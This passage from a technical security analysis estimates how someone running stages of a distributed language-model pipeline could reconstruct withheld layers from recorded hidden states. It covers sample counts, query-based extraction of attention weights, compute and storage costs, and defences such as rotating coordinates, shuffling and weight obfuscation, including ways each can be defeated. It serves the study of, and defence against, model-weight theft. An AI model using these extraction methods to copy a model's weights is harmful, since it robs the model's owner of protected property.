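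*Post-Training Pruning for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found something similar in an image generator that turns noise into a picture over many steps. Using more than 128 samples to decide which weights to remove made little difference, but taking all 128 from early steps or all from late steps gave consistently worse results. The experiment separates the effect of the number of samples from the effect of their variety, although it did not involve a replacement block.

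### A behaviour seen once in a million tokens

Suppose the withheld block contains a ReLU neuron that switches on for one token in a million, perhaps for a rare programming error. In $n$ independent tokens, the chance of never seeing it on is

$$(1 - 10^{-6})^n \approx e^{-n/1{,}000{,}000}$$

| Tokens recorded | Expected examples | Chance of no examples |
|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 0.07 | 94% |
| 1 million | 1 | 37% |
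| 3 million | 3 | 5% |
| 33 million | 33 | Almost zero |
| 4.1 billion | 4,096 | Almost zero |

The neuron has 4,096 incoming weights, and each example of it firing gives one equation about them, so determining them all takes at least 4,096 examples, or about 4.1 billion tokens of ordinary traffic. An approximate copy might need far fewer examples, since the inputs that activate the neuron probably resemble each other. But with 65,536 tokens, the operator most likely has no evidence that the neuron exists.

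The average error wouldn't reveal the problem. If the squared error is 1 on one token in a million and 0.01 on the rest, the average is about 0.010001. The operator has to test for rare behaviours directly, which means guessing what they are.

A good guess also greatly reduces the number of tokens needed to learn the behaviour. If the operator can write prompts that trigger the neuron once every 100 tokens, collecting 4,096 examples takes about 410,000 tokens, 10,000 times fewer than before.

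### Rounding errors

Rounding in the leaving states mostly averages out over many tokens. It matters more when the block's update is small, because the operator computes the update by subtracting two larger numbers. The common bfloat16 format rounds each number by up to 0.4%, so if the update is a tenth of the size of the hidden state, the error can be 4% of the update.

Errors in the recorded entering states do not average out. If the true states have variance $\lambda$ in some direction and the recording adds noise with variance $\nu$, least squares multiplies the coefficient for that direction by

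$$\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + \nu}$$

however many tokens the operator has. With $\nu = 0.01$, a direction with variance 1 loses 1% of its coefficient, while a direction with variance 0.01 loses half. The operator can avoid this by recording the states after compression, exactly as the withheld block receives them, rather than the more precise values from before.

### Choosing the inputs

Some operators can only record other people's traffic, some can write prompts, and some can send the block any vector. Writing prompts lets an operator seek out rare behaviours, but the layers before the block still determine which hidden states reach it. A Petals-style client can send arbitrary vectors, including ones that no text would produce, which makes some otherwise difficult problems easy.

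Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, prove this for a single attention head that outputs one number. The head scores each token $x_j$ against the last token $x_N$ by computing $x_j^\top W x_N$, turns the scores into attention weights with softmax, and returns the weighted average of the values $x_j^\top v$. The learner has to find the matrix $W$ and the vector $v$.

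With only one token, the attention weight is always 1, so the output is $x^\top v$. Sending $d$ one-token inputs, each with a single 1 in a different position and zeros elsewhere, reveals all of $v$.

The learner can also work out $W$ by sending two tokens. Suppose $v = (2, 1)$ and the learner sends (1, 1) followed by (0, 1), which have values 3 and 1. If the output is 2.5, the attention weight on the first token must be 0.75, because $0.75 \cdot 3 + 0.25 \cdot 1 = 2.5$. The difference between the two scores is then $\log(0.75/0.25) \approx 1.10$. Since the tokens differ only by (1, 0), this difference is the entry of $W$ in row 1, column 2. Each further query gives one more linear equation, so about $d^2$ queries determine $W$. For $d = 4{,}096$, that is 16.8 million. If $W$ has a low rank $r$, as it does when heads are narrow, a number of queries proportional to $rd$ is enough.

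Learning the same head from random examples is much harder, as Bhattamishra and colleagues point out, because the learner can't isolate one unknown at a time.

A real layer has many heads, and the observer sees only their sum. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, separate them by sending one altered token followed by $m$ copies of another. As $m$ grows, each head's attention to the altered token falls at its own rate. After subtracting the output for a single unaltered token, the response is

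$$\mathcal{R}(m) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \frac{c_h\, r_h}{m + r_h}$$

where $r_h$ depends on head $h$'s scores and $c_h$ on its values. Measuring this for $2H$ different values of $m$ determines every $r_h$ and $c_h$. The full method takes exactly $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries. It treats heads with identical scores as a single head, because no output can tell them apart.

That formula gives about 2.1 billion queries for a Llama-3.1-8B layer, which has 32 heads and 4,096 dimensions. An operator would be solving a different problem, because the method doesn't cover Llama's rotary position embeddings or normalisation and uses only one output number per query.

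Precision is a more serious obstacle. With 180-digit outputs, Kim and Kim recovered every head in all their tests, including a layer with eight heads and 128 dimensions that took 524,273 queries. When they rounded the outputs to ordinary 64-bit numbers, they succeeded in 99 of 100 trials with two heads and three dimensions, one of 100 with four heads, and none with eight. Pipeline networks typically send 16-bit numbers. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a single head can be recovered despite some error, but the permitted error shrinks as the layer gets wider.

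### Why depth weakens the guarantees

The theory of learning from random examples separates how much data a learner needs from how much computation it needs. For the networks that theorists usually study, a modest number of samples is enough in principle, according to *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (2023). But finding the right function may be impossible in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An operator could therefore have enough recordings and still get a large training error.

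Even networks with one hidden layer can be hard to learn from random examples. *Algorithms and SQ Lower Bounds for PAC Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (Diakonikolas, Kontonis and colleagues, 2020) shows that, for learners that rely on averages over many examples, the resources required can grow as the input dimension $d$ raised to a power proportional to the number of hidden neurons. *On the Hardness of Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2024) extends the difficulty to all polynomial-time learners if the outputs contain a little noise and standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Learners that can choose their inputs avoid this barrier. *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (2021) gives a polynomial-time method for them, with accuracy measured on normally distributed inputs.

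*Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) proves that networks with two hidden layers can be too hard to learn from random examples, even without noise. *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) shows that many such networks can be learned from chosen inputs, including most of those whose first layer has fewer neurons than the second layer and fewer than the number of input dimensions. Llama's feed-forward layers don't meet that condition, because they have 14,336 neurons for 4,096 input dimensions. Beyond some fixed depth, networks are too hard to learn in the worst case even with chosen inputs, if either of two common cryptographic assumptions is true.

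Chen and Li (2024), in *Provably learning a multi-head attention layer*, give the first guarantee for learning attention from random examples. They assume that every input number is independently +1 or −1 and that the heads are sufficiently different. For $m$ heads and texts of $k$ tokens, the number of examples grows like $kd$ raised to a power proportional to $m$. If that power is exactly 32 for 32 heads, learning the layer with 2,048 tokens and $d = 4{,}096$ would take about $10^{221}$ examples. Some such growth is unavoidable in the worst case, although the hard cases break the assumptions behind their method. They leave open whether anyone can efficiently learn a complete transformer layer in this way.

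Kim and Kim cover a simplified transformer layer with chosen inputs, but the layer has no residual connection or normalisation. They prove only that the number of queries needed is finite.

Several withheld layers in a row are harder to reconstruct than one because the operator can directly set only the input to the first. The input to the second is the first layer's output, which the operator knows only as accurately as they have recovered the first layer. *Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) identifies two further problems in ReLU networks. Some queries leave too few independent equations to determine a deeper layer's weights, and a neuron switching on in a later layer can be mistaken for one switching on in the layer under attack.

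Earlier attacks of this kind rarely got past the third layer. By fixing both problems, Liu and colleagues extracted almost all the weights of networks with eight layers of eight neurons, and the copies closely matched the originals on 73% of the input space. They assumed a known design, freely chosen inputs and 64-bit arithmetic. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) reached six hidden layers of 16 neurons from the predicted labels alone. A Llama layer has roughly a thousand times as many neurons as a layer in either of those networks, and its activation function is smooth, without the sharp switching points these attacks rely on finding.

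The hardness theorems concern the worst network of a given size, so they rule out a guarantee that enough recordings will lead to a good copy. They don't imply that an operator will fail. Some of the proofs build networks that act like ciphers, which a language model's layers presumably don't, and fitting replacement layers to real models already works fairly well.

### Measured, derived and unknown token counts

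| Tokens | Purpose | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 32,768 to 65,536 | Matrix across seven easily removed layers of Llama-3.1-8B | Measured: more text barely improves accuracy |
| About 33 million | One trained layer in place of ten | Estimated from the number of texts in one experiment |
| About 53,000 | All the weights of one layer | Derived by counting equations |
| About 426,000 | All the weights of eight layers | Derived by counting equations |
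| About 4.1 billion | 4,096 examples of a one-in-a-million behaviour | Derived, assuming independent tokens |
| Unknown | Full-size replacement, from random weights, for eight layers chosen by the owner | No experiment |

The larger budgets for compressing models, from 250 million to several billion tokens, don't fill the last row because those experiments started from original weights or had targets inside the gap. To fill it, researchers could train randomly initialised layers on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion boundary pairs and plot the error on new text. They would need separate curves for code, arithmetic and other specialised uses, since the curve for average text could flatten long before the replacement learned any of them.

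## What the reconstruction costs in compute and storage

Fitting a matrix across seven withheld layers of Llama-3.1-8B takes a few seconds of computing and about a gigabyte of storage. Training a full-size replacement for those layers on a billion tokens would take one fast GPU less than a day, though nobody knows whether that many tokens would be enough. The operator would also have to record 16 terabytes of hidden states, which a slow volunteer network might need years to produce.

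The compute and storage figures below are calculated, not measured, unless a source is named. Each of the seven withheld layers has 218.1 million weights, for a total of 1.53 billion, and $d = 4{,}096$. Compute is given in FLOPs, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

### The matrix

Suppose the operator fits the matrix to 65,536 tokens, as Yun and colleagues did. Each of the two products $X_\text{pre}^\top X_\text{pre}$ and $X_\text{pre}^\top \Delta$ has $d^2$ entries, and each entry takes $n$ multiplications and about as many additions. Solving the resulting equations takes roughly $\tfrac{2}{3}d^3$ FLOP to factorise the matrix and $2d^3$ to find the $d$ columns of $M$:

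$$\underbrace{4nd^2}_{4.4 \times 10^{12}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{8}{3}d^3}_{0.2 \times 10^{12}} \approx 4.6 \times 10^{12} \text{ FLOP}$$

Yun and colleagues do this computation in 64-bit precision, which is slow on many GPUs. Even at a trillion 64-bit operations per second, it would take about five seconds.

At 16-bit precision, a boundary pair takes 16 KiB, so 65,536 pairs take 1.07 GB. An operator who keeps only the two running products needs 268 MB at 64-bit precision, no matter how many pairs go into them.

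Producing the pairs takes more than 200 times as much compute as the fit. Running a token through a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and NVIDIA lists 8.03 billion parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, so 65,536 tokens take about $10^{15}$ FLOP. Even so, the 32 texts would take only about 12 seconds on an NVIDIA A40, where Yun and colleagues timed the intact model at 0.363 seconds for a 2,048-token text.

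### A full-size trained block

Training costs more per weight than running, because the computer also has to work out how each weight should change. The usual estimate is 2 FLOP per weight per token for the forward pass and 4 for the backward pass:

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{weights} \times \text{tokens}$$

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to train its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives nearly the same figure, $3.79 \times 10^{25}$. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens inside attention, which would add about 4% to the block's compute with 2,048-token texts.

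One pass over a billion tokens therefore costs

$$6 \times 1.53 \times 10^9 \times 10^9 \approx 9.2 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

Meta got 380 to 430 trillion FLOP per second out of each H100, a data-centre GPU, in the 405-billion-parameter run. At 400 trillion, the operator's run would take 6.4 hours on one H100 and cost about $20, assuming a rental price of $3 an hour. The weights, their gradients and the optimiser's running averages would occupy about 24 GB in a common setup, well within the H100's 80 GB of memory. Storing every pair would take 16.4 TB.

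### Compared with the original training

The original bill depends on a token count that is slightly vague. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* puts the training corpus at about 15 trillion tokens and gives an exact count only for the largest model. Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, a catalogue page with training details for the whole family, lists "15T+" for the 8B model. Taking 15 trillion,

$$6 \times 8.03 \times 10^9 \times 15 \times 10^{12} \approx 7.2 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

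which is about 79,000 times the cost of the billion-token run.

Microsoft lists 1.46 million H100-hours for the 8B model, about three times the estimate of about 500,000 at 400 trillion FLOP per second. Meta's GPUs may have run less efficiently on the smaller model, or the hours may include work outside the main run. If the operator's GPU ran at the 138 trillion FLOP per second implied by the reported hours, the billion-token run would take 18.5 hours.

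The comparison also slightly overstates how much compute the thief saves. Meta trained its smaller models for much longer than makes the best use of training compute, because a small model takes less compute to run afterwards. A rival who wanted a model this good, but didn't need it this small, could train a larger one on fewer tokens with less than $7.2 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. On the other hand, Meta used the 405-billion-parameter model to improve the smaller ones after their main training, so the 8B chat model's quality depends partly on a training run that used far more compute.

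The next table applies the token budgets from the distillation experiments to the seven-layer block. It assumes 400 trillion FLOP per second, and all columns after the first are calculated.

| Token budget | FLOP | Time on one H100 | Storage for all pairs | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33 million, used 20 times (LLM-Streamline) | $6.0 \times 10^{18}$ | 4.2 hours | 0.5 TB | 0.0008% |
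| 40 million (LoLCATs) | $3.7 \times 10^{17}$ | 15 minutes | 0.7 TB | 0.00005% |
| 700 million (RADLADS, upper figure) | $6.4 \times 10^{18}$ | 4.5 hours | 11 TB | 0.0009% |
| 1 billion (Puzzle, layer matching) | $9.2 \times 10^{18}$ | 6.4 hours | 16 TB | 0.0013% |
| 5 billion (MOHAWK) | $4.6 \times 10^{19}$ | 32 hours | 82 TB | 0.006% |

None of these experiments trained seven full layers from random weights on outer boundary pairs alone, so the table shows the resources their budgets would require but doesn't predict that the same budgets would work. The LoLCATs row is the least relevant, because that method trained only 0.2% of the model's weights.

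### When training runs through the surviving layers

Task-loss matching sends every token through the layers after the gap and sends the gradient back. The surviving weights don't change, so they cost 4 FLOP each instead of 6, but there can be a lot of them. How many depends on where the gap is. Counting layers from zero and including the output matrix, the cost of a billion tokens is:

| Withheld layers | Layers after the gap | FLOP per token | Compared with local fitting | Time on one H100 |
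|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 to 29 | 2 | $1.3 \times 10^{10}$ | 1.4 times | 9 hours |
| 10 to 16 | 15 | $2.4 \times 10^{10}$ | 2.7 times | 17 hours |
| 0 to 6 | 25 | $3.3 \times 10^{10}$ | 3.6 times | 23 hours |

Withholding early layers increases the compute this kind of training needs by less than a factor of four, which wouldn't deter anyone with enough compute for the local fit.

For a matrix, nearly all of the compute goes to the surviving layers. Yun and colleagues used 5,000 texts of 2,048 tokens, or 10.2 million tokens, to train theirs further on the model's predictions. With layers 23 to 29 missing and the inputs already recorded, this takes about $4 \times 10^{16}$ FLOP, with less than 3% going to the matrix itself. The further training uses almost 9,000 times as much compute as the original fit, but an H100 could do it in under two minutes.

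The training targets also take up storage. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so saving the original model's score for every possible next token would take 256 KB per position, nearly 16 times as much as a boundary pair. Saving only the top 100 scores, as Yun and colleagues did, takes about 600 bytes.

An operator who holds all the surviving layers can train on ordinary text at this stage without recording anything. Their own early layers produce $X_\text{pre}$, and the text provides the correct next token. Puzzle's later stage used 45 billion tokens. With layers 10 to 16 withheld, training on that many tokens would take $1.3 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, including running the ten earlier layers. That is about 900 H100-hours, or 0.18% of the original training compute. However, training on text alone can make the model behave less like the original.

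### Storing the pairs or using them once

Storing sixteen terabytes is inconvenient, but the operator can avoid most of it. To fit a matrix, the operator needs to keep only the running products. A block can be trained by updating its weights with each batch and then deleting the batch. Each pass takes the same compute, but deleted batches can't be used for a second pass. LLM-Streamline made 20 passes over its 33 million tokens, so a run of the same length without storage would need 660 million fresh tokens. If the network can supply them, fresh tokens should train the replacement at least as well as repeated ones.

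A compromise is to keep a rolling buffer. One terabyte holds 61 million pairs, enough to mix different texts in each batch and to use each pair several times before deleting it.

The operator could instead store the text and $X_\text{post}$ and recompute $X_\text{pre}$ when needed. This halves the storage to about 8 TB, since the text needs only 4 bytes per token. But if the gap starts at layer 23, running the 23 earlier layers takes $1.0 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per token, slightly more than training on the pair. Saving 8 TB of disk space would therefore more than double the compute, which is probably not worthwhile.

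### How long the network takes to produce the pairs

Long and colleagues report that Petals, a volunteer pipeline, reached 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-parameter model. This second-hand figure is the only one in these sources for a volunteer pipeline's throughput. An 8-billion-parameter model should be faster, and the figure presumably describes text generation, which is much slower than processing prompts.

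The other extreme is a single machine, which has no network delays. In Yun and colleagues' timings on an A40 GPU, 16 texts of 2,048 tokens each took 5.37 seconds, or about 6,100 tokens per second. Other text lengths and batch sizes in the same tests gave between 5,300 and 6,200 tokens per second.

Bandwidth sets a separate limit. Each hidden state is 65,536 bits, so a home connection of 20 megabits per second can carry at most 305 hidden states per second in each direction, and a 500-megabit connection can carry at most 7,600.

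| Throughput (tokens per second) | 65,536 tokens | 33 million | 1 billion | 5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (Petals, 70B model) | 3 hours | 64 days | 5.3 years | 26 years |
| 305 (limit of a 20-megabit link) | 3.6 minutes | 30 hours | 38 days | 190 days |
| 6,100 (one A40, no network) | 11 seconds | 1.5 hours | 1.9 days | 9.5 days |
| 7,600 (limit of a 500-megabit link) | 9 seconds | 1.2 hours | 1.5 days | 7.6 days |

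These times assume that the operator sees every token. An operator who sees only one request in 16, as with four evenly used replicas of each stage, would need a month instead of 1.9 days. A client who chooses the chain avoids this delay and can run several sessions at once.

Traffic is therefore the bottleneck in most of these cases. At 400 trillion FLOP per second, an H100 could train the block on 43,700 pairs per second, seven times as many as the A40 produces and 143 times as many as the 20-megabit link carries. The GPU can reuse buffered pairs while it waits for new ones. Compute becomes the limit only if the pipeline is very busy, the operator's GPU is much slower, or the operator trains on each pair many times. Storage becomes the limit if the operator keeps billions of pairs. None of these limits is a serious obstacle for a matrix.

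Even without a slow network, producing a pair takes more compute than training on it once. Running the whole model takes about $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ FLOP per token, while training the block takes $0.92 \times 10^{10}$. A participant who records other people's traffic gets the pairs as a by-product of running their own stages, but a client who sends a billion tokens of their own may have to pay to have them processed.

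Compute grows faster than storage as models get larger, because the size of a pair grows with $d$ while the number of weights in a layer grows roughly with $d^2$. The 405-billion-parameter Llama has 126 layers and $d = 16{,}384$. Withholding 28 of them, about the same fraction as seven of 32, leaves 89 billion weights to learn. A billion pairs would take 66 TB, four times the storage needed for the small model, and training on them would take about 370 H100-hours, 58 times the compute. That is 0.0014% of the compute used to train the original model, nearly the same share as for the small model.

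### What the price per token leaves out

The factor of 79,000 between the billion-token run and the original training has two parts:

$$79{,}000 \approx \underbrace{5.3}_{\text{fewer weights to train}} \times \underbrace{15{,}000}_{\text{fewer tokens}}$$

The factor of 5.3 follows from the withheld block having 19% of the model's parameters. It falls to 1.9 if the operator also has to produce the pairs. The factor of 15,000 assumes training on a billion tokens instead of 15 trillion, and no experiment has shown how good a replacement trained on a billion tokens would be. If the replacement needed 100 billion, training it would take 0.13% of the compute used to train the original model. If it needed all 15 trillion, training would take 19%, or just over half if the operator also had to produce the pairs.

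The main reasons to expect a number far below 15 trillion are that each pair supplies 4,096 target values and that the surviving layers already work. But repairing a model can still take a lot of compute even when its weights are already trained. Long and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model whose layers used mismatched coordinates took about 60% as much compute as training from scratch.

It is still possible to calculate how large the unknown number would have to be for a given level of protection. For this model, an excludability ratio of 0.1, for example, corresponds to $7.2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP. The operator would reach that total after about 8 trillion tokens if obtaining the pairs took no compute, or about 3 trillion if it did.

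## Defences that change or hide the boundary activations

A billion-token fit takes so little compute that an owner can't rely on the compute required to protect a withheld block. The owner can try to deny the operator usable boundary pairs. One defence keeps changing the coordinates of the hidden states that pass between stages, so that stages copied at different times don't work together. But it would hide almost nothing from someone who holds the stages on both sides of the withheld block. To stop that person, the network has to run the neighbouring stages under encryption or in protected hardware, or make sure that nobody holds both.

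### Changing the coordinates between stages

Long and colleagues, who work at Pluralis Research, designed Unextractable Protocol Models (UPMs) to stop an attacker from joining a network repeatedly and copying a different stage each time. At regular intervals, two neighbouring stages share a random invertible matrix $T$. The earlier stage multiplies its last weight matrix $V$ by $T$, and the later stage multiplies its first weight matrix $U$ by the inverse:

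$$V \to VT, \qquad U \to T^{-1}U$$

The changes cancel, because $VT\,T^{-1}U = VU$, so the model's output stays the same.

Suppose that the first stage only multiplies by $V$, the second only multiplies by $U$, and $T$ is a quarter turn:

$$V = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad U = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

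For the input (1, 2), the first stage sends (3, 2) and the second outputs (6, 2). After the change, the weights are

$$VT = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad T^{-1}U = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first stage now sends (−2, 3), and the second still outputs (6, 2). But an attacker who copied the first stage before the change and the second stage after it would get (4, −3).

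Anyone who knows $T$ can repair this mismatch. After several changes, the attacker needs the product of all the matrices in between, but a participant who has just joined knows only the latest one. New participants therefore have to wait for two changes before they get a stage.

In a transformer, the residual connections would carry the hidden state forward in its old coordinates. Each layer therefore gets four extra $d \times d$ matrices. Two convert the state on the residual connections, and two let the normalisation steps measure its original size. The matrices on the residual connections depend on the coordinates at both ends of a stage, so an attacker needs copies of all $S$ stages from within three consecutive changes. Long and colleagues put the chance of getting them within $N$ changes at about

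$$(N-2)(3pR)^S$$

where $p$ is the attacker's share of the nodes and $R$ is the number of replicas. For an attacker with 1% of the nodes in a network with ten stages and four replicas, this comes to about 0.07% over a year of changes every 30 seconds. Without the changes, the same attacker would almost certainly have every stage long before the year was over.

The defence adds little overhead. Long and colleagues report that, with a change every 30 seconds, Llama-3.2-1B needs about 3% more time, 0.1% more bandwidth and 10% more GPU memory. Repeated multiplication accumulates rounding errors, which at 16-bit precision eventually made the models unusable. Participants can avoid this by keeping a high-precision copy of their weights on disk and making a fresh 16-bit copy from it after every change. With that precaution, quality held steady through 10,000 changes, or about three and a half days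 at one change every 30 seconds.

Training is more sensitive to the choice of matrix. Random rotations and reflections left the smallest GPT-2 model with a final loss of 3.27, compared with 3.28 without the defence. Matrices that also stretched some directions raised the loss to as much as 5.09. Long and colleagues also had to replace Adam, a very common optimiser, with one called Muon. Adam stores squared gradients, which lose the signs needed to convert them to new coordinates. With Muon, changing coordinates every 100 steps slowed training by 1.6%.

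These results come from simulations on single machines. The design also assumes that most participants are honest, that no attacker has enough machines to run the whole model, and that outsiders can't read the data sent between stages. Another drawback, which Long and colleagues acknowledge, is that nobody outside the network can inspect the weights or disable a harmful model.

### The cost of repairing mismatched layers

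An attacker who copies every layer, but at different times, could try to repair the combined model by further training. Long and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.2-1B by scrambling the coordinates at every boundary between layers. They tried both Meta's weights and weights they had trained on FineWeb, a collection of web text. Before further training, the scrambled models had a perplexity above 60,000.

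Fine-tuning them on FineWeb to a perplexity of 20 took at least 60% of the compute needed to reach the same perplexity from random weights. Reaching a perplexity of 17 took at least 80% of a compute-optimal run, which for this model is 20 billion tokens. The attack was slightly harder when the matrices stretched some directions, and reaching 17 then took about as much compute as starting from scratch.

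The test behind the 60% figure differs from reconstructing a withheld block in two ways, so the figure is not an estimate of what reconstruction would require. First, every boundary in the test was wrong, whereas an operator missing one block still has layers that already work together. Second, text was the only training signal, whereas an operator with boundary pairs also knows thousands of target values for each token. Long and colleagues did not test regression on boundary pairs.

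They give some evidence that the number of wrong boundaries matters. The best step size for training was close to the one normally used for fine-tuning when only a few boundaries were wrong, and close to the one used for training from scratch when many were. This suggests that a model with few wrong boundaries keeps much more of what it has learned than one with many, although they don't report how much less compute it would take to repair.

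Recorded activations can also greatly reduce the compute needed for the repair. If the same inputs pass through a boundary twice, the second set of hidden states equals the first multiplied by the missing matrix. An attacker with enough independent states can solve for that matrix directly, which Long and colleagues say would bring the excludability ratio close to zero. They consider this impractical because the network sends data to pipelines at random, so the same inputs are unlikely to recur. That obstacle seems weaker for a model that serves the public, since an attacker can also be a customer and send the same prompt twice, though without choosing which replica handles it.

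### An operator with both neighbouring stages

Long and colleagues don't analyse someone who holds the stages on both sides of a withheld block throughout. The following argument is an untested inference from their construction.

At each change of coordinates, one of the two stages at a boundary generates the matrix and sends it to the other. An operator who runs both stages next to the withheld block therefore generates or receives every matrix used at the block's two edges. Honest participants discard these matrices after each change, but nothing prevents a dishonest one from keeping them.

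With the matrices, the operator can convert all the recordings back to one set of coordinates. Suppose the withheld block's output is (9, 7) in the coordinates that applied when the operator joined. After the quarter turn in the example above, the operator receives (−7, 9). Multiplying by the inverse of $T$ gives (9, 7) again. If the operator does this at both edges and keeps copies of the neighbouring stages from the same moment, layer-wise regression works as it would without the defence.

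In a busy pipeline, the operator might not need the conversion. A single A40 GPU reached 6,100 tokens per second with Llama-3.1-8B. At that rate, the operator would record 183,000 boundary pairs in the 30 seconds between changes, nearly three times as many as Yun and colleagues typically used to fit a matrix. At the six tokens per second reported for Petals, the operator would record only 180 pairs.

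Hiding the matrices from the neighbours wouldn't solve the problem either. The operator's later stage must be able to compute with the states it receives, so those states always match the weights the operator holds at that moment.

The protocol's answer is to make this position hard to get:

- It assigns places at random and doesn't reveal which stage a place belongs to.
- It can restrict each participant to a single stage.
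- New nodes wait for two changes, or one minute at the suggested rate, and nodes that have waited longer get places first.
- Nodes keep the stage they receive, so an attacker can't quickly switch between stages.
- The network checks each node's activations against its earlier ones and against those of other replicas.

Random assignment provides most of the protection, because an attacker with two identities can evade the limit of one stage per node. If nodes keep their stages, an operator who gets the stages on both sides of the withheld layers can record activations indefinitely.

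Activation checks don't address recording. *SENTINEL* (2026) also verifies the activations and gradients that pass between pipeline stages, to catch workers who corrupt training. An operator who computes everything correctly but saves a copy of the activations would pass both sets of checks.

Reconstruction would also weaken the protection against copying stages. In the earlier example, an attacker who can rebuild a missing stage needs only nine of the ten, and any nine will do. The same approximation then gives about a 5% chance of success over a year, instead of 0.07%. The true figure would be lower because the attacker would also need recordings from both sides of the missing stage. Even so, the chance that someone collects every stage isn't enough on its own to judge a network's safety.

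### Shuffling and other light disguises

A lighter defence is to shuffle the numbers in each hidden state. Some private inference systems do this because full encryption is slow. They encrypt the matrix multiplications but let the customer's computer calculate the nonlinear functions on unencrypted activations, which can make a transformer tens of times faster. To protect the weights, the server shuffles the activations into a new random order each time. Even 100 numbers have more than $10^{157}$ possible orders, too many to guess the right one.

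But an attacker doesn't have to guess. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, extracted the weights of Pythia-70m and GPT-2 from shuffled activations, at an estimated query cost of about one dollar. The extracted weights were in a different order from the originals but computed nearly the same function. The table gives perplexity on WikiText:

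| Weights | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Extracted | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Extracted and fine-tuned | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The fine-tuning took at most six minutes. Li and colleagues say that recovery becomes less accurate as models grow, and both of these models are very small. Their attacker also sees the activations around every linear layer, where the rank condition is enough to determine the weights. An operator who sees only the outer boundaries of several transformer layers has a much harder problem. In both settings, a huge number of possible keys doesn't make a disguise secure if the disguised data still contains clues.

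UPMs leave fewer clues of this kind because they mix all the numbers in a state together, while shuffling leaves each number unchanged. The attack on shuffled activations therefore wouldn't work on UPMs without changes.

Research on disguised weights points in the same direction. Some phone and laptop models split their work between an *enclave*, a protected part of the processor that the device's owner can't read, and an ordinary GPU. The enclave is too slow to run the whole model, so it disguises the weights and sends them to the GPU for the heavy multiplications. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, showed that seven published disguises are all combinations of four operations:

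$$\widetilde W = (W + S + L)\,D\,\Pi$$

Here $S$ is noise in a small fraction of the entries, $L$ is noise confined to a few directions, $D$ rescales the columns and $\Pi$ reorders them. None of these hides the directions of the columns well, because rescaling and reordering leave the directions unchanged and the two kinds of noise affect only a small part of each column.

Zhou and colleagues attacked five of these schemes and the full combination, using models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The copies averaged 90% to 91% accuracy, close to the 91.1% of an attacker who had the real weights. An attacker who lacked even the disguised weights averaged 62.5%. Changing the disguise regularly did not prevent the attack, because the attacker could compare several versions of the same weights.

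Zhou and colleagues then proposed a denser disguise that mixes both rows and columns. It reduced the attacker's accuracy to about the level of someone without the weights, but they tested it only against the attack they had built for the older schemes. It was also slow. In their prototype, one layer of BERT-Base took 903 milliseconds, of which the GPU's calculations took only about 5. The rest was spent disguising the data, moving it and recovering the results. The strongest earlier scheme took 923 milliseconds, so the delay comes mainly from dividing the work between the enclave and the GPU.

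This attacker had both the disguised weights and the public model that the owner had fine-tuned to make the target. An operator with boundary pairs may have neither, so the accuracies don't measure how likely that operator is to reconstruct a withheld block. However, they show that regularly changing a disguise cannot replace mixing the data thoroughly.

### What other measures deny the operator

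Apart from disguises, an owner can change what the operator is able to record:

| Measure | What the operator loses | What the operator still has |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding a long run of layers | Hidden states between the withheld layers | Both outer boundaries |
| Withholding scattered layers | Easy access to every gap, if assignment is random | A separate target for each layer |
| Withholding harder layers | A good fit from a simple matrix | All boundary pairs |
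| Withholding the end of the model | The leaving hidden states | The entering states and the model's answers |
| Encrypting the links | All boundary pairs, if the operator only relays data | All boundary pairs, if the operator holds both neighbouring stages |
| Limiting traffic | Large numbers of pairs | Accurate pairs |
| Adding noise | Accurate pairs | Averages over many pairs |
| Encrypting every stage or using enclaves | All boundary pairs | The model's answers |

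### Choosing which layers to withhold

Scattering the withheld layers across the model is probably a mistake if one party relays all the traffic, because that party could train a replacement for each layer separately, as in NVIDIA's Puzzle. Withholding a continuous run of layers would hide the activations between them, but this may not help much, since Wagner and colleagues repaired eight partly intact layers together about as well as one at a time.

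Scattering the withheld layers looks better if participants are assigned places at random. Suppose the owner withholds eight layers, each separated from the next by one stage that somebody else runs. An operator would need nine particular places to surround them all, instead of two for a continuous block. But the data would enter or leave the owner's machines 16 times per token instead of twice. If each crossing took 50 milliseconds, the crossings alone would take 0.8 seconds per token, compared with 0.1 seconds for a continuous block.

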